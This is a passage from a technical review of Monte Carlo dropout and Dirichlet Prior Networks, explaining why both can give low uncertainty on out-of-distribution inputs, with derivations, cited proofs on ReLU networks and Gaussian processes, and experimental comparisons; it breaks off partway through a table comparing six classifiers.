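# Inaccurate Uncertainty from Monte Carlo Dropout and Deep Prior Networks on Out-of-Distribution Inputs

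## What the two methods compute, and what accurate uncertainty would mean

Monte Carlo dropout (MC dropout) and Dirichlet Prior Networks (prior networks) are two methods for measuring how uncertain a neural network's predictions are. MC dropout runs one trained network many times with some of its units randomly switched off, and takes the spread of the results as the uncertainty. A prior network runs once and outputs a distribution over possible predictions, and the width of that distribution is the uncertainty. A system can use this uncertainty to decide which cases to pass to a person, e.g. letters whose zip codes a sorting machine can barely read. These cases should include inputs unlike anything in the training data, but both methods give low uncertainty on many such inputs.

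### Classifiers, confidence and unfamiliar inputs

A classifier assigns an input $x$, such as an image, to one of $K$ classes, and its designers fix the list of classes before training. In a neural network the last layer computes one real number per class, the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$. The softmax function turns them into probabilities,

$$p_c = \frac{e^{z_c}}{\sum_{k=1}^{K} e^{z_k}},$$

which are positive and sum to one. Training adjusts the network's weights so that the correct labels of the training examples get high probability. The largest of the $K$ probabilities is the softmax confidence, and people readily take it for the chance that the prediction is correct.

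Gal and Ghahramani (2016) warned against that reading in *Dropout as a Bayesian Approximation*, using a sketch of a two-class problem. Outside the range of the training data, the fitted function extrapolates, and where the resulting logit is large, the softmax gives a probability close to 1. In the sketch, a point far from every training example is assigned to class 1 with probability 1. Ordinary training doesn't prevent this. As Malinin (2019) pointed out in *Uncertainty Estimation in Deep Learning with application to Spoken Language Assessment*, it rewards high probability on the right labels at the training points but doesn't constrain the network's behaviour elsewhere.

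An out-of-distribution (OOD) input is drawn from a different distribution than the training data. Malinin formally defines an input $x^*$ as OOD if its probability density under the training distribution falls below some threshold $\delta$. Nobody knows that density for photographs, so in practice researchers take a second dataset and treat everything in it as OOD.

An OOD input can still belong to one of the $K$ classes. *Inspect, Understand, Overcome* (Houben, Abrecht and colleagues, 2021), a survey of safety methods for neural networks, mentions changed weather and new camera set-ups in driving; a blurred or rotated digit is the laboratory equivalent. Other OOD inputs belong to none of the classes. *A Survey of Uncertainty in Deep Neural Networks* (Gawlikowski, Njieutcheu Tassi and colleagues, 2021) gives the example of a network trained on pictures of cats and dogs that receives a picture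 of a bird, which would be a valid input for some other task. Only the rotated digit has a correct answer among the network's classes, and this affects how one can test the uncertainty.

Benchmarks do not always separate the two situations. In *Predictive Uncertainty Estimation via Prior Networks*, Malinin and Gales (2018) trained networks on MNIST, a standard set of handwritten digits, and tested them on a different collection of handwritten digits, photographs of digits in the street, and pictures of everyday objects. They counted all three datasets as OOD, although two contain only the ten digits the networks had learned. Detection was hardest on the other handwritten digits and easiest on the objects, so OOD inputs also differ in how far they are from the training data.

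Some shifts change the relationship between input and output without changing the input. Malinin's example is a model that predicts calories burned from pulse, blood pressure and walking distance. Two people with different metabolisms can have the same three readings and burn very different amounts, so no method that uses only the readings can detect the shift.

Researchers usually sort the uncertainty of a prediction by its source. Data uncertainty (aleatoric) comes from noise or overlapping classes, and more data would not remove it. Model uncertainty (epistemic) is uncertainty about which model is right given the training data, and more data reduces it. Malinin and Gales add distributional uncertainty, which comes from a mismatch between the test input and the training distribution. The usual Bayesian account, which MC dropout follows, treats distributional uncertainty as part of model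 uncertainty. The distinction matters in active learning, where a system selects the examples that people should label next. New labels from an unfamiliar region should improve the model, but labeling more examples where two classes overlap is a waste of money.

### Monte Carlo dropout

Dropout was already a common remedy for overfitting before anyone used it to measure uncertainty. Gal and Ghahramani changed what happens after training:

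1. Train the network with dropout. For each training example, draw a random mask that sets each unit in the chosen layers to zero with a fixed probability, e.g. 0.5, and update the weights using the units that remain.
2. At test time, keep the masks on. Standard dropout turns them off at this point and rescales the weights, so that one input always gives one answer.
3. Run the same input through the network $T$ times, with a fresh mask each time, and record the $T$ vectors of class probabilities.
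4. Average the vectors to get the prediction, and compute the uncertainty from their spread.

The method leaves the trained network unchanged, so it works on any network that already uses dropout. Gal and Ghahramani used 1,000 passes to draw smooth plots but found that ten gave a reasonable estimate of the mean. The passes can run in parallel, but Houben and colleagues estimate that they take 20 to 100 times as much computation as a single ordinary pass. Using dropout only in the last layer, a common way to reduce computation, lowers that estimate to 2 to 10 times.

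Gal and Ghahramani demonstrated the intended behaviour with LeNet, a small image network, which they trained on MNIST with dropout before its last layer. They gave it twelve images of the digit 1, each rotated further than the one before, and made 100 passes for each. The network classified the first five images as 1, the next two as 5 and the last five as 7. For the two images classified as 5, the softmax outputs for the leading classes varied across almost the whole range from 0 to 1 between passes. A single pass could have returned a confident 5, but the variation across passes showed that the prediction was unreliable. The demonstration covers only one digit and one network, and its inputs are rotated examples of a known class, so it tells us little about inputs from unfamiliar classes, such as images of birds.

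The name "Monte Carlo" refers to random sampling, and Gal and Ghahramani gave the sampling a Bayesian justification. The ideal Bayesian prediction averages over all settings $\omega$ of the weights, each in proportion to its posterior probability $p(\omega \mid X, Y)$ given the training inputs $X$ and labels $Y$. For a neural network of useful size nobody can compute this posterior. Variational inference puts a simpler distribution $q(\omega)$ in its place and adjusts $q$ until it lies as close to the posterior as its form allows, with closeness measured by the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence. For $q$ they chose the distribution that dropout already generates: take a learned weight matrix for each layer and set random columns of it to zero. Bringing $q$ close to the posterior then amounts to minimising

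$$-\int q(\omega)\,\log p(Y \mid X, \omega)\,d\omega \;+\; \mathrm{KL}\big(q(\omega)\,\|\,p(\omega)\big),$$

where $p(\omega)$ is the prior, the distribution over weights that one assumes before seeing any data. The integral penalises a poor fit to the training labels, and the KL term penalises straying from the prior. Ordinary dropout training approximately minimises this same quantity. The random mask for each example gives a one-sample estimate of the integral, and weight decay, the usual penalty on large weights, takes the place of the KL term. The probabilistic model behind the derivation is a deep Gaussian process, a layered relative of the Gaussian process, whose uncertainty depends on how similar an input is to the training points.

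The derivation shows that dropout training searches for the best $q$ within one particular family, but not that the family contains anything close to the posterior, or that its best member spreads its predictions out on inputs far from the data. Houben and colleagues describe MC dropout as a mainstay of safe machine learning, but they also list the objections that it risks overconfident false predictions, approximates the true posterior only crudely, and makes predictions that vary less than those of a deep ensemble (several networks trained separately from different random starts).

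### The Dirichlet Prior Network

Malinin and Gales accepted the Bayesian account of how uncertainty should behave but doubted that anyone could obtain it indirectly, by choosing a prior over millions of weights and an approximation to the posterior. They proposed training a network to output the desired spread of predictions directly.

To see what such a network outputs, take three classes and draw every possible vector of class probabilities as a point in a triangle. Each corner stands for certainty about one class, and the centre stands for $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$. The passes of MC dropout are a scatter of points in this triangle. A prior network outputs a smooth density over the triangle instead, namely a Dirichlet distribution,

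$$\mathrm{Dir}(\mu \mid \alpha) = \frac{\Gamma(\alpha_0)}{\prod_{c}\Gamma(\alpha_c)} \prod_{c=1}^{K} \mu_c^{\alpha_c - 1}, \qquad \alpha_0 = \sum_{c=1}^{K} \alpha_c .$$

Here $\mu$ is a vector of class probabilities, $\Gamma$ is the gamma function (the factorial extended to real numbers), and the positive numbers $\alpha_1, \dots, \alpha_K$ are the concentration parameters. Their sum $\alpha_0$ is the precision.

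The network obtains the concentration parameters by exponentiating its logits, $\alpha_c = e^{z_c}$. Its class probabilities are the mean of the Dirichlet, $\alpha_c/\alpha_0$, which is the softmax formula. Any ordinary softmax classifier therefore already outputs the mean of some Dirichlet, but it lacks a meaningful precision because ordinary training scores only the class probabilities. For example, adding 2.303 (the natural logarithm of 10) to every logit multiplies each concentration parameter by ten without changing the class probabilities.

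In a prior network, the precision measures how familiar an input is. Malinin and Gales want the network to output a Dirichlet with one of three shapes. For a clear example of a known class, the density should form a sharp peak near one corner. For a familiar but ambiguous input, such as one from a region where the classes overlap, it should form a sharp peak in the middle of the triangle, which represents high confidence that the classes are equally likely. For an OOD input, the density should be flat over the whole triangle, which means that every vector of class probabilities is as plausible as any other.

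The network learns these shapes from two datasets. One is the ordinary training set, on which the training loss favours sharp Dirichlets. The other contains inputs the designers chose as examples of OOD data, on which the loss favours flat ones. For CIFAR-10, a set of small photographs in ten classes, Malinin and Gales used CIFAR-100, a similar set with a hundred other classes. For MNIST, they generated artificial images near the edge of the digit data. MC dropout doesn't need a second dataset, which is perhaps the largest practical difference between the methods. A prior network's behaviour on OOD inputs that resemble neither dataset depends on how well its training generalises.

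Malinin and Gales place their model in a hierarchy with one layer for each kind of uncertainty:

$$P(c \mid x^*, D) = \int\!\!\int p(c \mid \mu)\; p(\mu \mid x^*, \theta)\; p(\theta \mid D)\; d\mu\, d\theta .$$

The factor $p(c \mid \mu)$ represents data uncertainty, $p(\mu \mid x^*, \theta)$ distributional uncertainty, and $p(\theta \mid D)$ model uncertainty, where $\theta$ is the weights and $D$ is the training data. In the prior network experiments, however, a single trained set of weights replaces the distribution over $\theta$. A prior network as normally used therefore does not represent model uncertainty in the strict sense, and its output does not show when training has produced a bad Dirichlet at some input.

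Malinin and Gales abbreviate their model as DPN, for Dirichlet Prior Network, and some papers call the same model a "Deep Prior Network". It is unrelated to methods that train a network to match the outputs of a randomly initialised "prior" network and use the error of the fit to measure uncertainty. The word "prior" is awkward even for the Dirichlet model, because the model's output depends on the input and on training. Malinin concedes in a footnote to his thesis that "Posterior Network" would have been a better name.

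### Measures of uncertainty

Both methods yield a collection of probability vectors for each input, and one still has to reduce the collection to a number. The simplest choice is predictive entropy. Average the vectors to get $\bar p$, and compute

$$H(\bar p) = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} \bar p_c \ln \bar p_c .$$

The result, in nats, ranges from 0, when one class has all the probability, to $\ln K$, when all $K$ classes are equally likely. It measures total uncertainty, whatever the source.

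Mutual information isolates the disagreement. It is the predictive entropy minus the average entropy of the individual vectors, which for MC dropout means

$$I = H(\bar p) - \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} H(p^{(t)}).$$

Suppose a two-class network makes two passes and gets $(0.5, 0.5)$ both times. The average is $(0.5, 0.5)$, and the predictive entropy is $\ln 2 = 0.693$. Each pass also has an entropy of 0.693, so the mutual information is 0. All of the uncertainty is data uncertainty, as for a picture that could equally well show either animal. Now suppose the passes give $(0.9, 0.1)$ and $(0.1, 0.9)$. The average and the predictive entropy are the same as before, but each pass has an entropy of only 0.325, so the mutual information is $0.693 - 0.325 = 0.368$. This part of the uncertainty comes from the choice of mask.

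If both passes give $(0.99, 0.01)$, predictive entropy is 0.056 and mutual information is 0. This result is right for a clear picture of a cat, but for a bird it is the failure this report examines. No measure computed from the passes can correct it, because the passes agree.

For a prior network the sums become integrals over the Dirichlet, and Malinin and Gales derive closed formulas for them, so no sampling is necessary:

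$$I = -\sum_{c=1}^{K} \frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0}\left(\ln\frac{\alpha_c}{\alpha_0} - \psi(\alpha_c + 1) + \psi(\alpha_0 + 1)\right),$$

where $\psi$, the digamma function, is the derivative of $\ln\Gamma$. The quantity has the same form as before but a different interpretation. With MC dropout the disagreement is between settings of the weights, and Malinin and Gales read it as model uncertainty. In a prior network the weights are fixed, and they read the spread as distributional uncertainty.

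A prior network also allows a measure that MC dropout lacks, the differential entropy of the Dirichlet density itself,

$$-\int \mathrm{Dir}(\mu \mid \alpha)\,\ln \mathrm{Dir}(\mu \mid \alpha)\,d\mu .$$

This is highest when the Dirichlet is flat and falls as the density concentrates in one place. The values below are in nats and come from the closed-form formulas. All three distributions have the mean $(1/3, 1/3, 1/3)$.

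| Dirichlet | Precision | Predictive entropy | Mutual information | Differential entropy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dir(1, 1, 1) | 3 | 1.099 | 0.265 | −0.69 |
| Dir(10, 10, 10) | 30 | 1.099 | 0.033 | −2.27 |
| Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1) | 0.3 | 1.099 | 0.844 | −13.0 |

Predictive entropy is the same for Dir(1, 1, 1), Dir(10, 10, 10) and Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1). Mutual information and differential entropy are both lower for the peaked Dir(10, 10, 10) than for the flat Dir(1, 1, 1), as they should be if the peaked one belongs to a familiar but ambiguous input. When the parameters fall below 1, the two measures move in opposite directions. Dir(0.1, 0.1, 0.1) concentrates its density at the corners of the simplex, so random draws from it are mostly confident but contradict one another. It is more uncertain than the flat distribution by mutual information, but far less uncertain by differential entropy. A prior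 network's uncertainty can therefore depend heavily on the measure used.

The negative values are valid because differential entropy, unlike the entropy of a list of probabilities, has no natural zero. Malinin therefore treats it as a relative measure, suitable for comparing two inputs but not for making absolute statements about one. Even its maximum, which a flat Dirichlet reaches, depends on the number of classes. It is −0.69 with three classes and −12.80 with ten.

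Malinin and Gales used a small artificial problem to show when the choice of measure matters. They generated points from three round clusters, one for each class, and trained a prior network with a single hidden layer of 50 units. When the clusters were well apart, predictive entropy and differential entropy were both low on the data and high elsewhere. They then widened the clusters until the classes overlapped. Predictive entropy became high in the overlap as well as far from the data, so it could not distinguish ambiguous points within the training data from points outside it. Differential entropy stayed low over the whole region of the training data and high outside it. Because the problem is two-dimensional and they knew exactly where the data ended, the experiment illustrates the measures well but is weaker evidence of how they would perform on photographs.

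### Testing whether the uncertainty is accurate

"Accurate" can mean several things here, and results that seem to contradict each other often rest on different meanings.

For inputs whose true label is on the network's list, the natural requirement is calibration: stated confidence should agree with the frequency of being right. Houben and colleagues give the standard illustration. If a network makes 100 predictions with confidence 0.9, then 90 of them should be correct. In symbols, with $\hat Y$ for the predicted class, $Y$ for the true one and $\hat P$ for the confidence, calibration requires

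$$\mathbb{P}(\hat Y = Y \mid \hat P = p) = p \quad \text{for every } p .$$

To measure the deviation, researchers sort $N$ predictions into bins by confidence, compare accuracy with average confidence in each bin, and average the gaps, giving each bin $b$ a weight proportional to the number $n_b$ of predictions in it:

$$\mathrm{ECE} = \sum_{b} \frac{n_b}{N}\,\big|\mathrm{acc}(b) - \mathrm{conf}(b)\big| .$$

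This is the expected calibration error. It applies unchanged to shifted or corrupted images of known classes. If blur lowers a network's accuracy from 95% to 60%, a method with accurate uncertainty would lower its average confidence to about 60% as well. If confidence falls only to 90%, the calibration error is at least 0.30.

Calibration has limits. It is a property of a set of predictions, so overconfidence on some inputs can cancel out underconfidence on others in the same bin. It also does not require confidence to be informative. With ten equally common classes, a network that gives every class 10% on every input is perfectly calibrated, but its predictions don't help tell one input from another. Calibration also depends only on the averaged class probabilities, so Dir(1, 1, 1) and Dir(10, 10, 10) have the same calibration error on any dataset, regardless of which precision is correct.

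The definition of calibration does not apply to the bird, because it compares confidence with how often $\hat Y$ equals $Y$, and $Y$ is not among the classes that $\hat Y$ can take. If every answer is counted as wrong, accuracy is 0 at every level of confidence, and no output can be calibrated. The probabilities for "cat" and "dog" sum to one, so the larger is at least 0.5, and even a network that spreads its probability evenly would be overconfident by 50 percentage points. Adding a class for "none of these" would make calibration possible again, but the right probability for that class would depend on how often unknown objects appear, which the designers do not know. Malinin and Gales justify asking for a flat Dirichlet on such inputs by the principle of insufficient reason, which treats all possibilities alike when nothing favours any of them. This is a reasonable convention, but it cannot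 be checked against an observed frequency.

Researchers therefore usually test uncertainty on unknown classes by ranking inputs. They compute an uncertainty score for every input in an in-distribution test set and an OOD set, then report the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve). The AUROC is the probability that a random OOD input gets a higher score than a random in-distribution one. Chance is 50% and perfect separation is 100%. Computing it requires knowing which dataset each input came from, but not the input's true label. It can be used with predictive entropy, mutual information or differential entropy.

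AUROC's weakness is that it depends only on the order of the scores. Suppose a two-class network gives predictive entropies between 0.001 and 0.002 nats on familiar inputs and between 0.003 and 0.004 on OOD ones. The AUROC is 100%, even though an entropy of 0.004 nats or less means the network is more than 99.9% confident on every OOD input. Dividing all the scores by a thousand, or applying any other transformation that preserves their order, would leave the AUROC unchanged. A good AUROC shows that some threshold separates these two datasets. Finding that threshold requires examples of the OOD data, and a system in use may receive a different kind.

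A poor AUROC is just as easy to misread. If many familiar inputs are truly ambiguous, their predictive entropy should be high, so OOD inputs may not rank above them even though the method has made no error on the familiar inputs. The poor score then comes from using total uncertainty to detect unfamiliarity.

Another test compares an approximate Bayesian method with the posterior it approximates. Researchers can compute the posterior exactly for some models, including Gaussian processes in regression, and can approach it with long sampling runs for small neural networks. They can then compare the spread of the dropout passes with the posterior's spread at any input, including inputs without labels. This comparison tests the level of the uncertainty, but the result depends on the posterior used as the reference. Malinin observes that common approximations assume priors chosen for convenience,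 such as independent Gaussians over the weights, and that these need not produce predictions that diverge on unfamiliar inputs. A method could match such a posterior exactly and still be confident about the bird. A prior network with a single set of weights has no weight posterior to compare with, and the precision it gives to an unfamiliar input reflects the targets and OOD examples that its designers chose for training.

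## Monte Carlo dropout on points far from two training classes

The easiest way to check whether dropout passes disagree on unfamiliar inputs is to use a problem that can be plotted. In *The Peril of Popular Deep Learning Uncertainty Estimation Methods*, Liu, Pagliardini and colleagues (2021) drew 200 points from each of two tight Gaussian clusters in the plane, centred on (−2, −2) and (2, 2), and trained classifiers to separate them. They then computed the uncertainty over the surrounding plane. Nearly all of this area is OOD, including points such as (10, 10), which lies on the line through both centres, beyond the cluster at (2, 2). The work was a workshop poster and its models are small by present standards, but the failure it found has a mathematical explanation that also applies to larger networks.

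### Where each classifier is uncertain

The dropout network had one hidden layer of 300 rectified linear units (ReLUs). A ReLU outputs its input if the input is positive, and zero otherwise. With a dropout rate of 0.5 and 100 passes per point, the network's uncertainty was high only in a band along the decision boundary, the diagonal line midway between the clusters. Its uncertainty was low on the far side of each cluster from the boundary.

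A Bayesian network trained by Hamiltonian Monte Carlo (HMC) showed the same pattern. HMC draws weight settings from the posterior itself and uses the gradient of the posterior density to make long moves. It is usually more accurate than variational inference but too slow for large datasets. The Gaussian process, by contrast, gave uncertain predictions everywhere except near the two clusters.

Liu and colleagues tried to fix the failure by varying the dropout rate, regularisation and activation function, and by using up to 10,000 units and four hidden layers, but the main observation did not change.

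They then repeated the test on images. They trained the same kinds of model on the MNIST digits 0 and 1, picked an image $x^0$ of a 0 and an image $x^1$ of a 1 at random, and formed the combinations

$$t\,x^1 + (1-t)\,x^0, \qquad -1 \le t \le 2 .$$

Values of $t$ between 0 and 1 blend the two digits. Values outside that range continue the line past one of them, so at $t = 2$ the 1 has twice its brightness and the 0 is subtracted from it. The results are averages over 100 such pairs. Every model classified more than 99.9% of the ordinary test images correctly and was most uncertain near $t = 0.5$. Only the Gaussian process was uncertain below 0 and above 1. The dropout network had low uncertainty there, as did two Bayesian networks, one trained by HMC and the other by mean-field variational inference, which gives each weight an independent Gaussian distribution.

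Two details of this experiment limit the conclusions one can draw from it. If pixel values run from 0 to 1, the combination at $t = 2$ can contain values as low as −1 or as high as 2, which no scanner produces. The Gaussian process also had the advantage of using 20 features from a hidden layer of a separately trained network as inputs, rather than pixels, so its success depends partly on those features.

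Dropout did much better on real digits from unfamiliar classes. When Liu and colleagues gave the same kind of network the whole MNIST test set, its average uncertainty was 0.037 on images of 0, 0.020 on images of 1, 0.330 on images of 2, and between 0.434 and 0.496 on each of the digits 3 to 9. The maximum entropy for two classes is 0.693, and a prediction of 80% against 20% has an entropy of 0.500. The gap between familiar and unfamiliar digits is large, although averages do not show how many individual images have overlapping values. Dropout was probably more uncertain on the unfamiliar digits because a 5 or an 8 shares strokes with both training digits and so falls near the decision boundary, where dropout is uncertain anyway.

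For photographs, Liu and colleagues trained a ResNet-18, a standard image network with 18 layers, on CIFAR-10 and tested it on images from CIFAR-100. They added dropout at a rate of 0.2 after every convolutional layer and averaged 20 passes. The network reached 89% accuracy on the CIFAR-10 test set. It did better with dropout at test time than without it, but many CIFAR-100 images still received confident predictions, some above 0.9. Liu and colleagues give no AUROC for this test, so it shows that confident errors occur but is a poor guide to how well the scores rank the two datasets.

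### Why the passes agree far from the data

With any fixed dropout mask, the network is an ordinary ReLU network with fewer units. Each ReLU is either on or off at a given input. As long as none of them switches, the logits are an affine function of the input, $z(x) = Vx + a$. The points where ReLUs switch divide the input space into a finite number of convex regions, each with its own matrix $V$ and vector $a$.

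Now take an input $x$ and move outward along the ray $rx$ as $r$ grows. A straight line that leaves a convex region cannot enter it again, and there are only finitely many regions, so beyond some distance the ray stays in one region for good. Write $v_c$ for the row of $V$ that belongs to class $c$, and $s_c = v_c \cdot x$ for the slope of that class's logit along the ray. In the last region $z_c = r s_c + a_c$, and the softmax gives

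$$p_k = \frac{1}{1 + \sum_{c \neq k} e^{-r(s_k - s_c) - (a_k - a_c)}} .$$

If the logit of class $k$ has the largest slope in that direction, every exponent in the sum tends to minus infinity and $p_k$ tends to 1. The network's confidence in class $k$ therefore approaches 100%, even though there is no training example nearby.

Hein, Andriushchenko and Bitterwolf (2018) proved this for a single network in *Why ReLU networks yield high-confidence predictions far away from the training data*. Their theorem covers fully connected, convolutional and residual layers with ReLU or leaky ReLU activations, and average or max pooling. It requires that $V$ have no two identical rows in any region. Then, for almost every $x$ and any $\varepsilon > 0$, confidence exceeds $1 - \varepsilon$ far enough along the ray. Dividing the logits by a constant, a common way to improve calibration, does not prevent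 this, since the largest slope remains the largest.

Dropout can break the condition on $V$. If a mask removes every active unit in some layer, the logits no longer depend on the input, and all rows of $V$ are zero. With hundreds of active units and a dropout rate of 0.5, this is unlikely enough to ignore, but in a very small network it could happen often enough to matter.

MC dropout averages the network's predictions over random dropout masks. Far along the ray, each pass assigns almost all the probability to one class, so the average probability of a class tends to the share of masks under which the network predicts that class. For two classes and 20 passes, the limits are as follows.

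| Passes that agree | Averaged prediction | Predictive entropy (nats) |
|---|---|---|
| 20 of 20 | 1.00 / 0.00 | 0 |
| 19 of 20 | 0.95 / 0.05 | 0.20 |
| 18 of 20 | 0.90 / 0.10 | 0.33 |
| 15 of 20 | 0.75 / 0.25 | 0.56 |
| 10 of 20 | 0.50 / 0.50 | 0.69 |

The entropy is therefore only 0.20 nats if 19 of 20 passes agree. Mutual information has the same limit, because the average entropy of the passes, which is subtracted from the total, tends to zero. Far from the data, both values depend on the ray's direction but not on distance.

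In the direction of (1, 1), the upper cluster's logit grows fastest under nearly every dropout mask, so the passes agree at (10, 10) and would agree even more closely at (1000, 1000). In the direction of (1, −1), which runs along the decision boundary, small differences between masks determine the predicted class, so the passes disagree. MC dropout can therefore report high uncertainty far from the data, but only where the decision boundaries under different masks diverge.

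By the same argument, it also matters how one combines the passes. Liu and colleagues define their uncertainty as the entropy of the averaged prediction, but their appendix describes it as the average entropy of 100 passes. The average entropy doesn't measure disagreement between passes, and for a ReLU network it tends to zero along almost every ray, even where the dropout masks split evenly between the two classes.

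In *Know Your Limits*, Ulmer and Cinà (2020) proved a related result for averages of several ReLU networks, including dropout passes and ensembles. If a single input feature grows without limit and each network's $V$ in the outermost region has no zero entries, then maximum softmax probability, the variance of the class probabilities, predictive entropy and mutual information all converge to fixed values. The theorem does not imply that these values are low, which is consistent with the table above. On a synthetic dataset of two interlocking crescents, Ulmer and Cinà found large open regions where dropout's uncertainty was constant. The exceptions followed the decision boundaries and were more extensive where the averaged networks differed more.

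None of these limits applies directly to photographs. Hein and colleagues point out that arbitrarily high confidence requires an unbounded input space, whereas pixel values have a minimum and a maximum. The theorem therefore does not explain the CIFAR-100 result. The MNIST combinations are an intermediate case. They leave the permitted range of pixel values, and the argument for rays works for any straight line, but it describes the limit as $t$ goes to infinity and may not hold at $t = 2$.

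### Why a Gaussian process behaves differently

A Gaussian process classifier also computes a real-valued score and converts it to a probability, but the score depends on similarity to the training points. A kernel function measures the similarity. Liu and colleagues used the radial basis function (RBF) kernel in the plane,

$$k(x, x') = \exp\left(-\frac{\lVert x - x' \rVert^2}{2\ell^2}\right),$$

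where the length scale $\ell$ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. With $\ell = 1$, the similarity between (10, 10) and the centre of the upper cluster is $e^{-64}$, or about $10^{-28}$.

Let $k_*$ be the vector of similarities between a test input $x_*$ and the training points, $K$ the matrix of similarities among the training points, and $\hat f$ the most probable scores at the training points. Liu and colleagues use the Laplace approximation, which replaces the posterior over scores with a Gaussian around its peak. The score at $x_*$ then has mean and variance

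$$k_*^\top \nabla \log p(y \mid \hat f), \qquad k(x_*, x_*) - k_*^\top (K + W^{-1})^{-1} k_* ,$$

where $W$ measures the curvature of the log-likelihood at $\hat f$. As $k_*$ shrinks to zero, the mean goes to 0 and the variance returns to its prior value $k(x_*, x_*)$. The score's distribution is then symmetric about zero, so the averaged probability is exactly one half and the entropy reaches its maximum. In a ReLU network the logit differences grow with distance, while here the evidence for either class fades.

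A neural network can have this property if its units respond to distance. Hein and colleagues proved it for RBF networks, whose logits are weighted sums of RBF kernels centred on the training points. With $K$ now the number of classes, all class probabilities lie within $\varepsilon$ of $1/K$ once the distance $d$ to the nearest training point satisfies

$$d^2 \ge \frac{1}{\gamma}\ln\frac{A}{\ln(1 + K\varepsilon)},$$

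where $\gamma = 1/(2\ell^2)$ and $A$ is the largest total difference between two classes' weights. For two classes, $\ell = 1$, $A = 100$ and $\varepsilon = 0.01$, a distance of 4.2 is enough.

The theorem of Liu and colleagues is narrower than their abstract, which claims that Gaussian process methods always give high uncertainty on OOD data. The theorem proves only that, with two classes, low similarity to the training data implies high uncertainty. An ordinary input in a thinly sampled region can also have low similarity to every training point, so high uncertainty does not imply that an input is OOD. The theorem also takes the kernel as given. If the kernel assigns high similarity to an OOD input and a training point, the theorem's condition fails and the Gaussian process can be confident. In the MNIST experiment, the kernel compared learned features, so an odd image with features similar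 to those of a 1 would have had high similarity to the training data. Distance-aware networks are designed partly to prevent this.

### Whether the approximation is to blame

The HMC results of Liu and colleagues are evidence against blaming the failure on dropout's crude variational approximation to the posterior. HMC samples from the posterior without first choosing a simple family of distributions, yet it failed on the same inputs. This evidence is not conclusive, because a finite HMC run is still an approximation and the paper gives the sampler's settings without showing that it had converged.

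*On out-of-distribution detection with Bayesian neural networks* (D'Angelo and Henning, 2021) argues more generally that even exact Bayesian inference can produce model uncertainty that is useless for detecting OOD inputs. Suppose a model class contains only two functions, $g$ and $h$, which differ at every input, and that $g$ generated the training data. After enough observations, the exact posterior puts all its weight on $g$. Model uncertainty is then zero everywhere, including where there is no data.

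Uncertainty is high on OOD inputs only if the functions that remain plausible after training agree near the training data and disagree elsewhere. Whether this happens depends on the prior over functions, which in a neural network follows from the architecture and the prior over weights.

Real networks can represent far more than two functions, and D'Angelo and Henning addressed this by studying infinitely wide networks, which need no approximation for regression. Under a suitable prior over its weights, a Bayesian network becomes a Gaussian process as its hidden layers become infinitely wide. The kernel of this process depends on the activation function, and its posterior for regression has an exact formula. They drew 20 points from two Gaussian clusters centred on (−2, −2) and (2, 2), as in the study by Liu and colleagues, and used the class labels as regression targets. The infinitely wide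 ReLU network fitted the labels well, but its posterior spread did not follow the distribution of the data. The RBF kernel gave low uncertainty around the clusters and high uncertainty elsewhere.

The formula for the posterior variance shows the reason:

$$\sigma^2(x_*) = k(x_*, x_*) - \sum_i \beta_i(x_*)\, k(x_*, x_i) .$$

For an RBF kernel, the first term is constant and the sum is large only near training points, so the variance is roughly a constant minus an estimate of the data's density. This approximation does not hold for the kernel of a ReLU network, because its prior variance $k(x_*, x_*)$ changes with the size of the input and its values do not fall steadily with distance.

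D'Angelo and Henning also ran HMC on finite networks for classification, a setting closer to the dropout experiments. In the ReLU network, disagreement was low in large areas without data. Networks with cosine or RBF activations behaved much more like the RBF kernel. The comparison isn't entirely even because the ReLU network had 5 hidden units, the cosine network 100 and the RBF network 500. There is also no proof that the analogy with density estimation holds for classification, where the posterior has no closed form.

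Their results on images weaken the case for simply imitating a Gaussian process. They performed Gaussian process regression on pairs of MNIST digits. The OOD data were either the other eight digits or FashionMNIST, a set of small pictures of clothing. The table gives average AUROC in percent.

| Kernel | Other digits | FashionMNIST |
|---|---|---|
| RBF, length scale 1 | 84.9 | 89.3 |
| RBF, length scale 5 | 89.2 | 97.9 |
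| RBF, length scale 10 | 88.4 | 99.0 |
| Infinitely wide ReLU network | 88.4 | 99.5 |

The RBF kernel no longer has the advantage it had in the plane. D'Angelo and Henning attribute this partly to pixel distance being a poor measure of image similarity, since some OOD images lie closer to the training images than some in-distribution test images do. The ReLU kernel scores high, but when they searched two-dimensional slices of image space for the points where it was most certain, they found images that barely resembled digits. Its high scores therefore don't mean that its uncertainty follows the data.

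To answer their argument, one would have to define which inputs count as OOD and prove that a given architecture and prior produce high uncertainty on them. *Being Bayesian, Even Just a Bit, Fixes Overconfidence in ReLU Networks* (Kristiadi, Hein and Hennig, 2020) gives a partial answer for ReLU networks. It proves that approximate Gaussian distributions over the weights, such as Laplace approximations, prevent arbitrarily high confidence far from the data. As an empirical check, D'Angelo and Henning suggest sampling inputs from the regions where a model is certain and seeing whether they look like training data, which avoids having to collect every possible kind of OOD input.

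They also doubt that high uncertainty on all OOD inputs is always desirable. A model that correctly assumes the function is periodic can predict well outside the range of its data, and in their example it had about half the test error of an RBF model. Its confidence outside that range is justified, but it means the model's uncertainty can't be used to detect OOD inputs.

### The 2025 comparison of six classifiers

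In *Calibrated and uncertain?*, Grefsrud, Buanes and Blaser (2025) tested MC dropout and five other methods on synthetic data, with the true class probabilities known at every point. Each input is a point in the plane. Its angle is uniformly random, and its distance from the centre follows a gamma distribution that differs between the two classes, so the classes form broad, overlapping rings. They built two datasets, A and B, and trained on between 250 and 10,000 points. The tails of the training data begin at a radius of about 30 in dataset A and 20 in dataset B. The two OOD sets lay farther out, one at radii from 80 to 120 and the other at radii from 700 to 1,000.

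The neural networks had three hidden layers of 200 ReLUs. For MC dropout, Grefsrud and colleagues used a dropout rate of 0.3 and 200 forward passes. They measured uncertainty as the standard deviation of the class probability. On OOD inputs, they looked for a probability near 0.5 and a high standard deviation.

| Method | How it represents uncertainty | Result on OOD inputs |
|---|---|---|
| MC dropout | Random masks in one network | Probability near 1, uncertainty near 0 |
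| Ensemble | 20 separately trained networks | Probability near 1, uncertainty near 0 apart from one noisy case |
| Ensemble with conflictual loss | 20 networks, half biased towards each class | Probability near 1, uncertainty near 0 |
| Evidential deep learning | One network that outputs a Dirichlet, trained without OOD examples | Noisy probabilities around 0.9 on A, near 1 on B; uncertainty mostly near 0 |
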